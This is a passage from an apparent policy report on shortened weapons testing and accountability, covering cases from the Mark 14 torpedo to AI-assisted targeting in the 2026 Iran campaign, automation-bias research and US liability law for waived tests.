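The Pentagon had a similar experience with Maven, which it first funded without well-defined requirements in order to get the software quickly. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables because the contracts did not clearly say what they owed. They have since been adding performance measures to new contracts. Maven's managers also tested products without much delay by giving several vendors small contracts and trying their software before committing to a large purchase.

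GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so they are not a representative sample of federal AI purchases. GAO also did not measure how many months of delay each obstacle caused.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14, the Navy's main submarine torpedo when the United States entered the Second World War, went to war without proper testing. The Navy skimped on testing to save money more than time. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, so peacetime crews fired them with dummy warheads and recovered them. The new exploder, which was meant to sense a ship's magnetic field and go off beneath the keel, was also so secret that few crews knew about it.

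The Navy had fired an early version of the exploder at a real hull with a live warhead only twice, in 1926, and one shot failed. If *p* is the chance that a shot fails, the chance of at most one failure in two shots is 1 − *p*². That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.97, so the trial could not rule out, at 95% confidence, an exploder that failed 97% of the time.

From December 1941, submarine captains reported torpedoes that passed under their targets, exploded early or hit without exploding. The Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed the weapon, tended to blame the crews' aim. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire several torpedoes through a fishing net off Western Australia. The holes in the net showed that the torpedoes were running about 11 feet too deep.

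Correcting the depth exposed a problem with the magnetic exploder, which often went off too soon, and the Pacific Fleet ordered its submarines to switch it off in June 1943. This exposed a fault in the contact exploder. In July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at one large Japanese ship, and most hit without exploding. Lockwood's staff fired torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff and dropped warheads from a crane. They found that a direct hit often jammed the firing pin, so the best-aimed shots were the most likely to fail. Crews had a better pin by autumn, nearly two years into the war.

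The tests that finally found the faults needed little more than a net, a cliff and a crane, and the Navy could have run them before the war for the price of a few torpedoes. Each fault had hidden the next, which can happen with software too. If Tally's camera feed is so poor that officers ignore its rankings, nobody will learn that the rankings are wrong until someone repairs the feed.

### The F-35 and production before testing

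The Pentagon saved time at first on the F-35. It wanted to replace several ageing kinds of fighter at once and expected computer simulation to find most of the faults, so it began buying aircraft in 2007, when flight testing had barely started. Building a weapon while still testing it is called concurrency. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the decision to buy so early "acquisition malpractice".

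The Pentagon kept the tests but allowed production to begin before they were complete, so every fault the tests found was already in finished aircraft. In 2013 GAO reported a projected cost of $1.7 billion to fix such faults over ten years of production.

The law forbids full production until operational testing is complete, but it did little to limit the number of untested F-35s. By the time the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had delivered about 1,000 aircraft under what was officially low-rate production.

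Another delay began in July 2023, when the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s because the software for their upgraded computers was not ready. The manufacturer kept building the jets during the pause. When the Pentagon began accepting them again a year later, they had a partial version of the software that was good enough for training but not for combat.

Supporters of concurrency can point out that the Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for combat in 2015, almost nine years before approval of full production. Waiting for every test would have kept older and more vulnerable aircraft in service for longer. A $1.7 billion repair bill is small for a programme that costs hundreds of billions. But building fewer aircraft until the main tests were done would have been cheaper and still given pilots some early jets to learn on.

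The Air Force is taking a similar risk with its new training jet, the T-7. It decided to begin production in April 2026, although most developmental testing will not finish until April 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026).

Concurrency, or starting production before testing is finished, is less risky for AI than for aircraft because copying a software fix to every user is much cheaper than rebuilding 1,000 aircraft. This advantage disappears if nobody notices the fault, or if the software has already selected the wrong building as a target.

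### The mine-resistant vehicles

The mine-resistant vehicles that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq from 2007 are probably the best American case for fast procurement. The Pentagon ignored the Marines' request for two years, then sent thousands of the vehicles within about a year of making them its top purchasing priority.

It could do this partly because it asked for very little that was new. The V-shaped hull dated from the bush wars of southern Africa in the 1970s, and several companies already sold vehicles that used it. The Pentagon gave contracts to nine companies, tested sample vehicles against bullets and explosives at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, and stopped buying designs that did badly. Trials with ordinary troops continued in stages during production, and the test office followed the results and pressed for improvements.

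This was also concurrency, but the testers looked first at the danger the vehicles were meant to protect against. They left other questions until later, such as how the vehicles handled on bad roads, and some soldiers died as a result. The vehicles were tall and heavy and tended to roll over. Three American soldiers drowned in Afghanistan in June 2008 when theirs rolled into a canal. The Pentagon responded with rollover training and, in 2009, bought a lighter model with better suspension for Afghan terrain.

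Sending them early still looks right, because troops could learn to manage the faults, which were less deadly than the roadside bombs. The equivalent for targeting software would be to test how it handles protected buildings before testing the layout of its menus.

### Drone boats in 2025

The Navy's drone boats were part of Replicator, a $1 billion programme that the Pentagon launched in 2023 to acquire thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. The Navy had already received more than 100 of one type, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). It was still testing the software that would let these boats operate on their own. No public report describes a formal waiver, but production had run ahead of software testing, much as with the F-35.

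Three tests off California went wrong within about three months. In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their commands and sat idle, and crews spent the night towing them ashore. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force" unless the software was corrected and checked at once. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. These details come from a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

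On 23 June a GARC capsized the boat that was towing it out of the harbour and threw the captain into the water. The naval command in charge told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had started the engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (Isegoria, 2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, gives a fuller account. It reports that an operator on the dock had accidentally released the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. The software, made by L3Harris, then tried to move the boat 80 metres away from every other object, but the boat was still tied to the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control. Another crew rescued the captain, who was not seriously injured.

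In July a drone boat stalled during a demonstration. While officials were working on its software, a second one hit it at speed and jumped over its deck. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both this collision and the June accident, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the added software.

After the June accident, the Navy halted the activity for a safety review and added procedures. According to Manson, the boats also got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clear display of their current mode. After the July collision, the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris stood by its software and said the operator who made the mistake in June was not its employee. Replicator still delivered only hundreds of drones by the deadline instead of the thousands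 it had targeted.

These failures all happened in tests, which exist to find faults before the boats are used in battle. That is a good defence when a boat stalls far from anyone, but a weaker one when a person is in the water beside a boat that nobody on the scene can switch off. The Navy could have required the button, a simple precaution, before the first tow.

Some of the boats have since done well. In June 2026 a Corsair, the type that apparently stalled in the collision, rescued a helicopter crew from the sea (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). The Navy had sent it to the region only in March. A month after the rescue, three Corsairs struck a naval maintenance site in Iran, the first American attack of its kind, according to Barrett (2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). If the Navy had waited for flawless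 boats, it would not have had these in time. Finding faults in 2025 may also have helped the Navy get them to work.

### The Army's new command network

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) puts maps, messages, drone feeds and AI tools from dozens of companies into one display. Anduril won a $100 million contract in July 2025 to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft, and said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

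On 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype's security, wrote in a memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk" (Reuters, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, 2025). "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," he wrote. Any authorised user could open any application or data, whatever their clearance. The system also ran third-party applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws still to be examined.

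Chiulli thought haste was part of the cause. In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes him describing a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that the company had already dealt with the problems as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, said the memo had helped the Army rank and reduce the weaknesses. By early October, less than a month after the memo, the Army said it had done so.

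Nobody has reported a break-in. But the early version kept no record of what users did, so an intruder might have left no trace.

The case supports both sides to some extent. The Army skipped security checks on some applications to build quickly, and Chiulli, an official with the authority to object, caught this while the system was still a prototype. If the Army's account is right, the repairs took weeks, whereas the F-35's took years. The outcome might have been worse if Chiulli had worked for the team building the system, or had needed to record his objection as a "risk of inaction", as officials now must when they refuse a request to use counter-drone weapons.

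The Army now puts every application through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it joins the network, an official told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). The scans continue while troops use the software, and in one recent test the system automatically isolated an application that was behaving oddly. Vendors that could not meet the security requirements have to stay out.

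In July 2026, after ten months of work on the prototype, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready for wider use. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tried it against a mock enemy in the Mojave Desert, called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). During the exercise, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system, and others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. Ten months is very fast for a military network, and the early security objection does not seem to have slowed the work much.

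### The cases that nobody records

All of these cases drew attention because something went wrong or many lives were at stake. An office that skips a test and gets a good radio has no reason to tell anyone, and neither does an office that tests a radio, finds nothing wrong and fields it six months late. Suppose the Pentagon fields 100 systems after full testing and 100 after shortened testing, and three of the first group and six of the second fail badly. A historian would find the nine failures but not the 94 systems that arrived early and worked, and might conclude that shortened testing is disastrous.

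Hindsight makes it harder to tell whether a skipped test led to a failure, because every programme leaves something untested and an investigator who looks for a skipped test afterwards will nearly always find one.

Even a well-reported failure is hard to judge without knowing the number of successes. In November 2025 two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests, one after falling 8,000 feet. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that the company called such incidents "isolated examples" from hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. Anduril did not say how many of those flights had failed, so outsiders can't tell whether two crashes are many or few.

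The harm from delay is even harder to observe. Nobody can identify the soldiers who would have lived if a drone had arrived six months earlier. The mine-resistant vehicles are a partial exception. Army units received different vehicles at different times, so economists could compare the units' casualties, but nobody has settled how many lives the mine-resistant ones saved.

The Army could make the same kind of comparison for a program like Tally by giving it to some brigades a few months before others. Every brigade, including those still waiting, would have to keep the same records of its own casualties and the protected buildings it hit.

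## Whether an operator under time pressure can carry the responsibility

Armed forces that shorten their tests can still say that a person approves every strike. Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, who said in March 2026 that "the final decision is always made by a human". He also said AI tools gave his leaders in seconds what used to take hours or days. If the Army skips the test that would have shown Tally confusing clinics with command posts, the officer at the screen is the last person who can catch the mistake. It is fair to hold him responsible for missing it only if he had a real chance to notice it.

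### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each one was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation and could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI program or a human analyst, and randomized whether the advice was right.

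They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The civilians came from a study by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries.

On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9% for the civilians. These rates look low partly because they include the trials in which the AI was right, about half of the total. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the civilians.

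These figures also leave out cases where the cadets had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed with them. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets were right 77% of the time. If they did equally well in the main task, they started with the wrong answer in 23% of the trials where the AI was also wrong. Together with the 8% in which they switched to the AI's wrong answer, they would have accepted about three in ten of its mistakes. If Tally ranked 1,000 buildings a day and got 1% of them wrong, an officer with the same record would approve about three of the ten mistakes.

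That is only a rough guide, because the participants were cadets looking at pictures for course credit, not targeting officers in a war. A serving officer has more practice but may be exhausted, with a commander waiting for an answer. The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using Tally sees its ranking first and may never form his own view.

The civilians are a worse substitute for trained crews. They got 52% right in practice, barely better than chance, so many of them may have been guessing and had little reason to defend their first answer. They also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they could not show that West Point's training caused it.

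The most important finding for procurement is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers said the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but in 4.6% when they said testing was still under way. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. So officers may well use information about testing sensibly if they have it. But an officer who wrongly assumes that Tally passed its operational test will trust it too much, even though it is reasonable to trust a tested system more.

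A little training could make operators rely too much on AI. In the nine-country study, people who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the problem levelled off among those who knew most. Better software may not help the checker either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

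The West Point experiment tested only bad advice, so it didn't measure how often people miss something the software fails to mention. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Students with an automated aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed about 3%. Tally could cause the same kind of error by omitting that a building has become a clinic.

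The effect of time pressure is less clear. Everyone in the West Point experiment had a time limit, which the researchers varied along with the difficulty of the pictures. In a 2009 study by Stephen Rice and David Keller, people searching aerial photographs for targets relied more on an automated aid when they had less time. Relying on it more is sensible if the aid is usually right, but it also weakens the human check when the software is working fastest.

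### Whether accountability makes people check

Armies could try to solve this by telling operators they will answer for any mistake. In 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer automation errors if they expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance. Students who had to answer for other parts of the task showed no such improvement. An army that judges its operators mainly on speed might therefore get little extra checking from them.

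Telling people that they would be accountable worked less well on professionals than on students. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, it made no significant difference to airline pilots, although the pilots who already felt accountable checked more often and made fewer errors. Pilots know that a mistake may kill them and their passengers, so a reminder from a researcher probably adds little. Targeting officers may be more like the pilots than the students.

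Whom observers hold responsible afterwards is a separate question, which researchers have studied in experiments. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to blame the machine, and they partly excused the humans. In James Igoe Walsh's 2015 American survey experiment, people still held military and political leaders responsible for an autonomous weapon's failures but also blamed its designers and programmers.

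Tally is different because an officer approves its recommendations. The closest evidence comes from research on automated cars. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more. This fits Elish's "moral crumple zone", but the participants were reading short stories about car crashes, so the finding may not apply to a court martial.

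### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system is an example of trained soldiers supervising fast software in war. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one and displays it as a symbol on a screen. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was used mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles, which left crews very little time to think.

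Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as a radar-homing missile. The aircraft's friend-or-foe signal, a coded radio reply that identifies it to its own side, was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they launched a missile that killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

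Britain's Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004. The software's definition of a radar-homing missile was too broad for the war in Iraq, so it classified a friendly aircraft coming in to land as a missile. The crew had trained on general threats but not on recognising false alarms, and was still waiting for equipment that would have linked it properly to headquarters. If the crew had held fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. The Register (2004) described the crew as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology.

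A day later, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted his plane, but nobody died. On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the software had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers from standby to ready so that they would be prepared, without realising that the order would launch a missile. The system fired because it was in automatic mode.

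The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found three main weaknesses:

- The friend-or-foe system performed very poorly. Exercises had shown this many times before the war, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it.
- Air defence units did not share enough information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
- The operating method was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not the war they were in.

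The board could not establish the exact cause of each shootdown. It judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, almost certainly destroyed at least eight, and prevented any damage or deaths from them. A crew that waited to be certain of its target might have let a missile through.

Some arithmetic shows the third weakness. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days the board examined, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 1,000, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong 82% of the time. At one mistake in 10,000 sorties, he would still have been wrong in about three cases out of ten.

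An operator could not work this out in a minute from a symbol on a screen. The people who designed the training and the operating rules could have, and they had seen the friend-or-foe system fail in exercises. The operators were the last check on the Patriot system, but the Army had trained them to defer to it.

The board recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. Philip Coyle, a former head of the test office, suggested a quicker remedy, telling the *Los Angeles Times* that if crews couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane, they needed much more restrictive rules for opening fire.

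### Minutes per target in Iran

The 2026 campaign against Iran was much faster than the invasion of Iraq. Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Harding reports 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry also cite the book *Project Maven* for a later rate of 5,000 targets in a day.

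The published figures do not include the number of people who checked these targets. The best clue comes from before the war. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. The table shows how much time each target would get if 20 or 200 reviewers worked 12-hour shifts, did nothing else, and never checked the same target twice.

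| Targets a day | Time per target with 20 reviewers | Time per target with 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 342 (average over 38 days) | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
| 500 (average over the first 11 days) | 29 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 1,000 (first 24 hours) | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 5,000 (highest reported rate) | 3 minutes | 29 minutes |

The first two rows treat each strike as a separate target, although several strikes may hit the same one. Central Command probably had more than 20 reviewers, and staff could have checked many of the targets long before the war. But reviewers also have other work, and a second opinion on every target would halve the time available for each review.

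An operator with fourteen minutes might be able to compare two satellite photographs, but probably could not find out from scratch what a building is used for. A check made years earlier helps only if somebody has kept it up to date.

### What is known about Gaza

Reporting on Israel's war in Gaza describes much shorter checks. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in *+972 Magazine* and Local Call about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people were to be militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that a sample check had found it wrong about 10% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

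Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in less than two 12-hour shifts. At 20 minutes each, the same ten would need more than three months. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly on it, and confirming that they were men would have saved very few of them.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. The military also uses a system called Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack.

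Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. Relying on a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, much of the responsibility moves from the officer at the screen to whoever set that level, as it would move to the official who set an error limit for Tally. No official inquiry appears to have publicly established that either system caused a particular civilian death.

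### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign against Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed at least 157 people, including 120 pupils, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026), though other counts are higher. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American targeting data still listed it as a military site.

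A UN fact-finding mission published the main official findings in September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Rona (2026) explains in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission blamed a reckless failure to verify the target, but he argues that it could have made a more convincing case. The White House rejected the mission's report.

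These findings concern verification and do not establish what part AI played. The Pentagon's inquiry might, but it was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). All other accounts of the cause come from unnamed officials, who disagree with one another.

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. They said the compound was probably on a list the military had built over decades, and that people had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. Software that compares old and new images might have caught the change. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that in September, Bloomberg's sources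 said the Pentagon inquiry had identified outdated intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

Both accounts could be true. People could have left the wrong label in the database years earlier, and faster targeting could have given nobody time to question it. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites press reports that an analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a program not connected to the main targeting database.

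In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's Cohen cites sources who said the targeting databases contained warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. This makes the case look less like automation bias. On this account, people overruled software that was right, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did in 1988 when it rejected its combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner. A more sceptical officer at the screen might not have saved the school, because senior commanders made the decision to ignore the warnings.

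Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still can't correct the main intelligence databases by itself. Reviewers will therefore see more warnings, and will need enough time to investigate them and the authority to delay a strike while they do.

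## Who has been held to account after past failures

The changes to Maven may help prevent another strike like the one in Minab, but they don't make anyone answer for that one. People harmed by a military failure can sue, and the defendant may have to explain its actions and pay damages. Otherwise they depend on the armed forces to investigate and discipline their own members. American law blocks most such lawsuits, so accountability depends heavily on these internal investigations and discipline.

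### Suing the government

Under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, people can sue the United States when a federal employee's carelessness injures them, but troops mostly can't. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members' claims for injuries "incident to service". Rudolph Feres had died in a barracks fire in New York State, and his widow blamed a faulty heating system. In a companion case, an Army surgeon had left a towel in a soldier's stomach. Congress has since let troops file medical malpractice claims with the Pentagon, but the rule otherwise stands. If Tally, the hypothetical targeting program, mistook an American position for an enemy one, the wounded soldiers would receive disability benefits but could not make the government explain in court why nobody had tested the program.

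Two exceptions in the Act itself can block claims by foreign civilians. One excludes claims arising from combat in wartime, and the other any claim arising in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the foreign-country exception depends on where the injury happened, so the patients in Tally's clinic could not avoid it by showing that officials had waived the program's test in Washington.

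The Act also protects discretionary decisions, which require an official to make a judgment about policy, even if that judgment is bad. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine argued that federal officials had licensed it without test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because an official has no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

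A waiver can therefore protect the government in court as well as save time. Suppose a military drone being tested in Nevada crashes into a house. If the programme office had skipped a mandatory safety test, the family might well be able to sue. If the Barrier Removal Board had waived the test, the government could argue that the waiver was the kind of policy judgment the Act protects. That argument would fail if a statute required the test, because the board has no power to waive statutory tests.

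The officials who signed the waiver would be safe from personal lawsuits either way. Since 1988, federal law has made the government the defendant in place of an employee who was doing his job, even when one of the exceptions then defeats the claim. Officers could once be held personally liable. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas recalled that the court held a Navy captain liable in 1804 for seizing a Danish ship, although he was following the Secretary of the Navy's orders. In 1852 the court upheld a judgment against a colonel who had seized an American merchant's goods in Mexico.

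### Suing the manufacturer

With the government out of reach, injured people often sue the company that made the equipment. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash in training, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The Pentagon's contract required it to open outward. The court gave manufacturers a defence against state-law claims over design faults if they meet three conditions:

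- the government approved precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the manufacturer warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

The defence exists because a lawsuit over a design that the government chose is in effect a lawsuit over the government's choice. It does not generally cover stock products or faults that the specifications did not address. In the court's example, if the government specifies how much cooling an air conditioner must provide but not how to build it, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still include whatever safety features state law requires.

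Some appeals courts stretched this reasoning to protect contractors from almost any state-law claim connected with combat. *Hencely* ended that in April 2026. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, a logistics company, built a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, confronted him before he reached a larger crowd, and the blast fractured Hencely's skull and injured his brain. Army investigators mainly blamed Fluor, which had let the man borrow tools he did not need and walk around the base unsupervised for nearly an hour.

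The lower courts dismissed Hencely's lawsuit because the attack took place in a war zone. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three. Thomas wrote that a contractor has a defence when the government told it to do what it is being sued for, but Hencely says the Army told Fluor to do the opposite. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* reports the view that contractors will now have to show a close link between their conduct and a specific federal policy. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says the ruling replaces a blanket rule with a case-by-case inquiry. Hencely has not won any money yet, because the ruling only sent his case back to the lower courts.

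### What a waived test does to the contractor's defence

Suppose an American soldier whom Tally mistook for an enemy sues the company that made it. The table compares two versions of the program.

| *Boyle* condition | The Army specified and tested Tally | The Army bought Tally as a commercial product and waived the test |
|---|---|---|
| The government approved precise specifications | Probably met, if Army engineers reviewed the feature at fault | Probably not met, because the contract describes a result and leaves the design to the company |
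| The product conformed to them | The test report is good evidence | The company has to prove it some other way |
| The company disclosed the dangers it knew about | Depends on what it knew and told the Army | The same, though it may know of fewer dangers |

A waiver that protects the government could therefore expose the manufacturer to liability, because a company that wants the defence needs evidence that officials examined the design. In a 1989 case over the deaths of five Navy divers aboard the submarine *Grayback*, a federal appeals court held that a rubber stamp does not count as approval. If an official approves Tally in an afternoon because the board has excused it from testing, that approval comes close to a rubber stamp.

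The duty to disclose, by contrast, can discourage testing. It covers only dangers the company knows about, so a company that never looked for faults has nothing to disclose. A waived test may leave it honestly unaware of a danger. But ignorance would not help a company that failed to meet the other two conditions.

The company might also use *Hencely* to argue that the military itself decided to skip a test. That would probably be a good defense against a complaint about the Army's test, but a poor one against a complaint that the company did too little testing of its own, unless the Army had told it not to do more. An "any lawful use" clause would not help much either, because it settles who chooses the use but doesn't specify how the model should work.

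Even if the maker lost the defence, the soldier would still have to prove that Tally was defective or its maker careless, and that this caused his injury. The evidence would include classified targeting data, which the government can refuse to release. Courts also have little experience applying product liability law to AI models.

### Paying for a product with known faults

The government can also sue a company that knowingly bills it for something other than what the company promised. Under the False Claims Act, a fraud law from the Civil War, it can recover three times its loss. A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

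*Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) made fraud claims harder to win when officials knew about the problem. A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, and her parents learned that many of its staff lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court allowed fraud claims over broken requirements that a bill does not mention, but only if the requirement really mattered to the government's decision to pay. The court said that paying in full despite knowing that a company has broken a requirement is "very strong evidence" that the requirement did not matter.

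Suppose Tally's contract allows mistakes on no more than 1% of protected buildings. The vendor knows that the true rate is 3% and bills the Army without saying so. If the Army finds out later and stops paying, it has a strong case. But if an Army engineer reported the 3% rate in January and the Army kept paying until a strike hit a clinic in July, the vendor can argue that the limit didn't matter to the Army, since it kept paying for six months after the report.

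A waived test makes it harder to tell whether a false accuracy figure mattered to the Army, because waiving the test doesn't mean the Army knew the program would fail it. The vendor might argue that the Army can't have cared much about accuracy if it stopped checking. The Army could reply that it skipped the test because it trusted the vendor's figures, which would make a false figure matter more. That reply is much stronger if the Army recorded this reason when it granted the waiver. The vendor's argument is strongest for urgent purchases, since officials who deploy equipment despite known deficiencies will usually pay for it too.

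### What followed three mistaken attacks

None of the lawsuits so far concerns an AI system that chose the wrong target. The best evidence of how the United States responds to such mistakes comes from three attacks in which its forces misidentified their targets.

| Attack | Official finding | Discipline | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people | The crew misread correct data under stress | None; superiors dropped a proposed letter of censure for one officer | $61.8 million for the families, in a 1996 settlement |
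| A gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 | Human error, made worse by failures of procedure and equipment | Administrative penalties for 16 people, including a general; no criminal charges | About $6,000 for each death, $3,000 for each injury and $5.7 million towards a new building |
| A drone strike in Kabul in 2021 killed 10 civilians, seven of them children | An honest mistake, caused partly by confirmation bias and poor communication | None | The Pentagon offered condolence payments and help with resettlement, without announcing an amount |

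Families of some of the passengers on Flight 655 sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court in California rejected both claims. It treated the naval fighting in the Persian Gulf as a time of war, though Congress had not declared war. The judges reasoned that forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they attack, even by mistake. They thought it made no sense to impose such a duty on the Navy's suppliers if the Navy itself did not owe one to the passengers.

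*Hencely* may have reopened the question of whether suppliers can be held liable. Thomas reasoned that the combat exception protects the military's own decisions. The Navy plainly made the decision to fire at the airliner, but a confusing display could be the manufacturer's choice if the Navy had not specified it.

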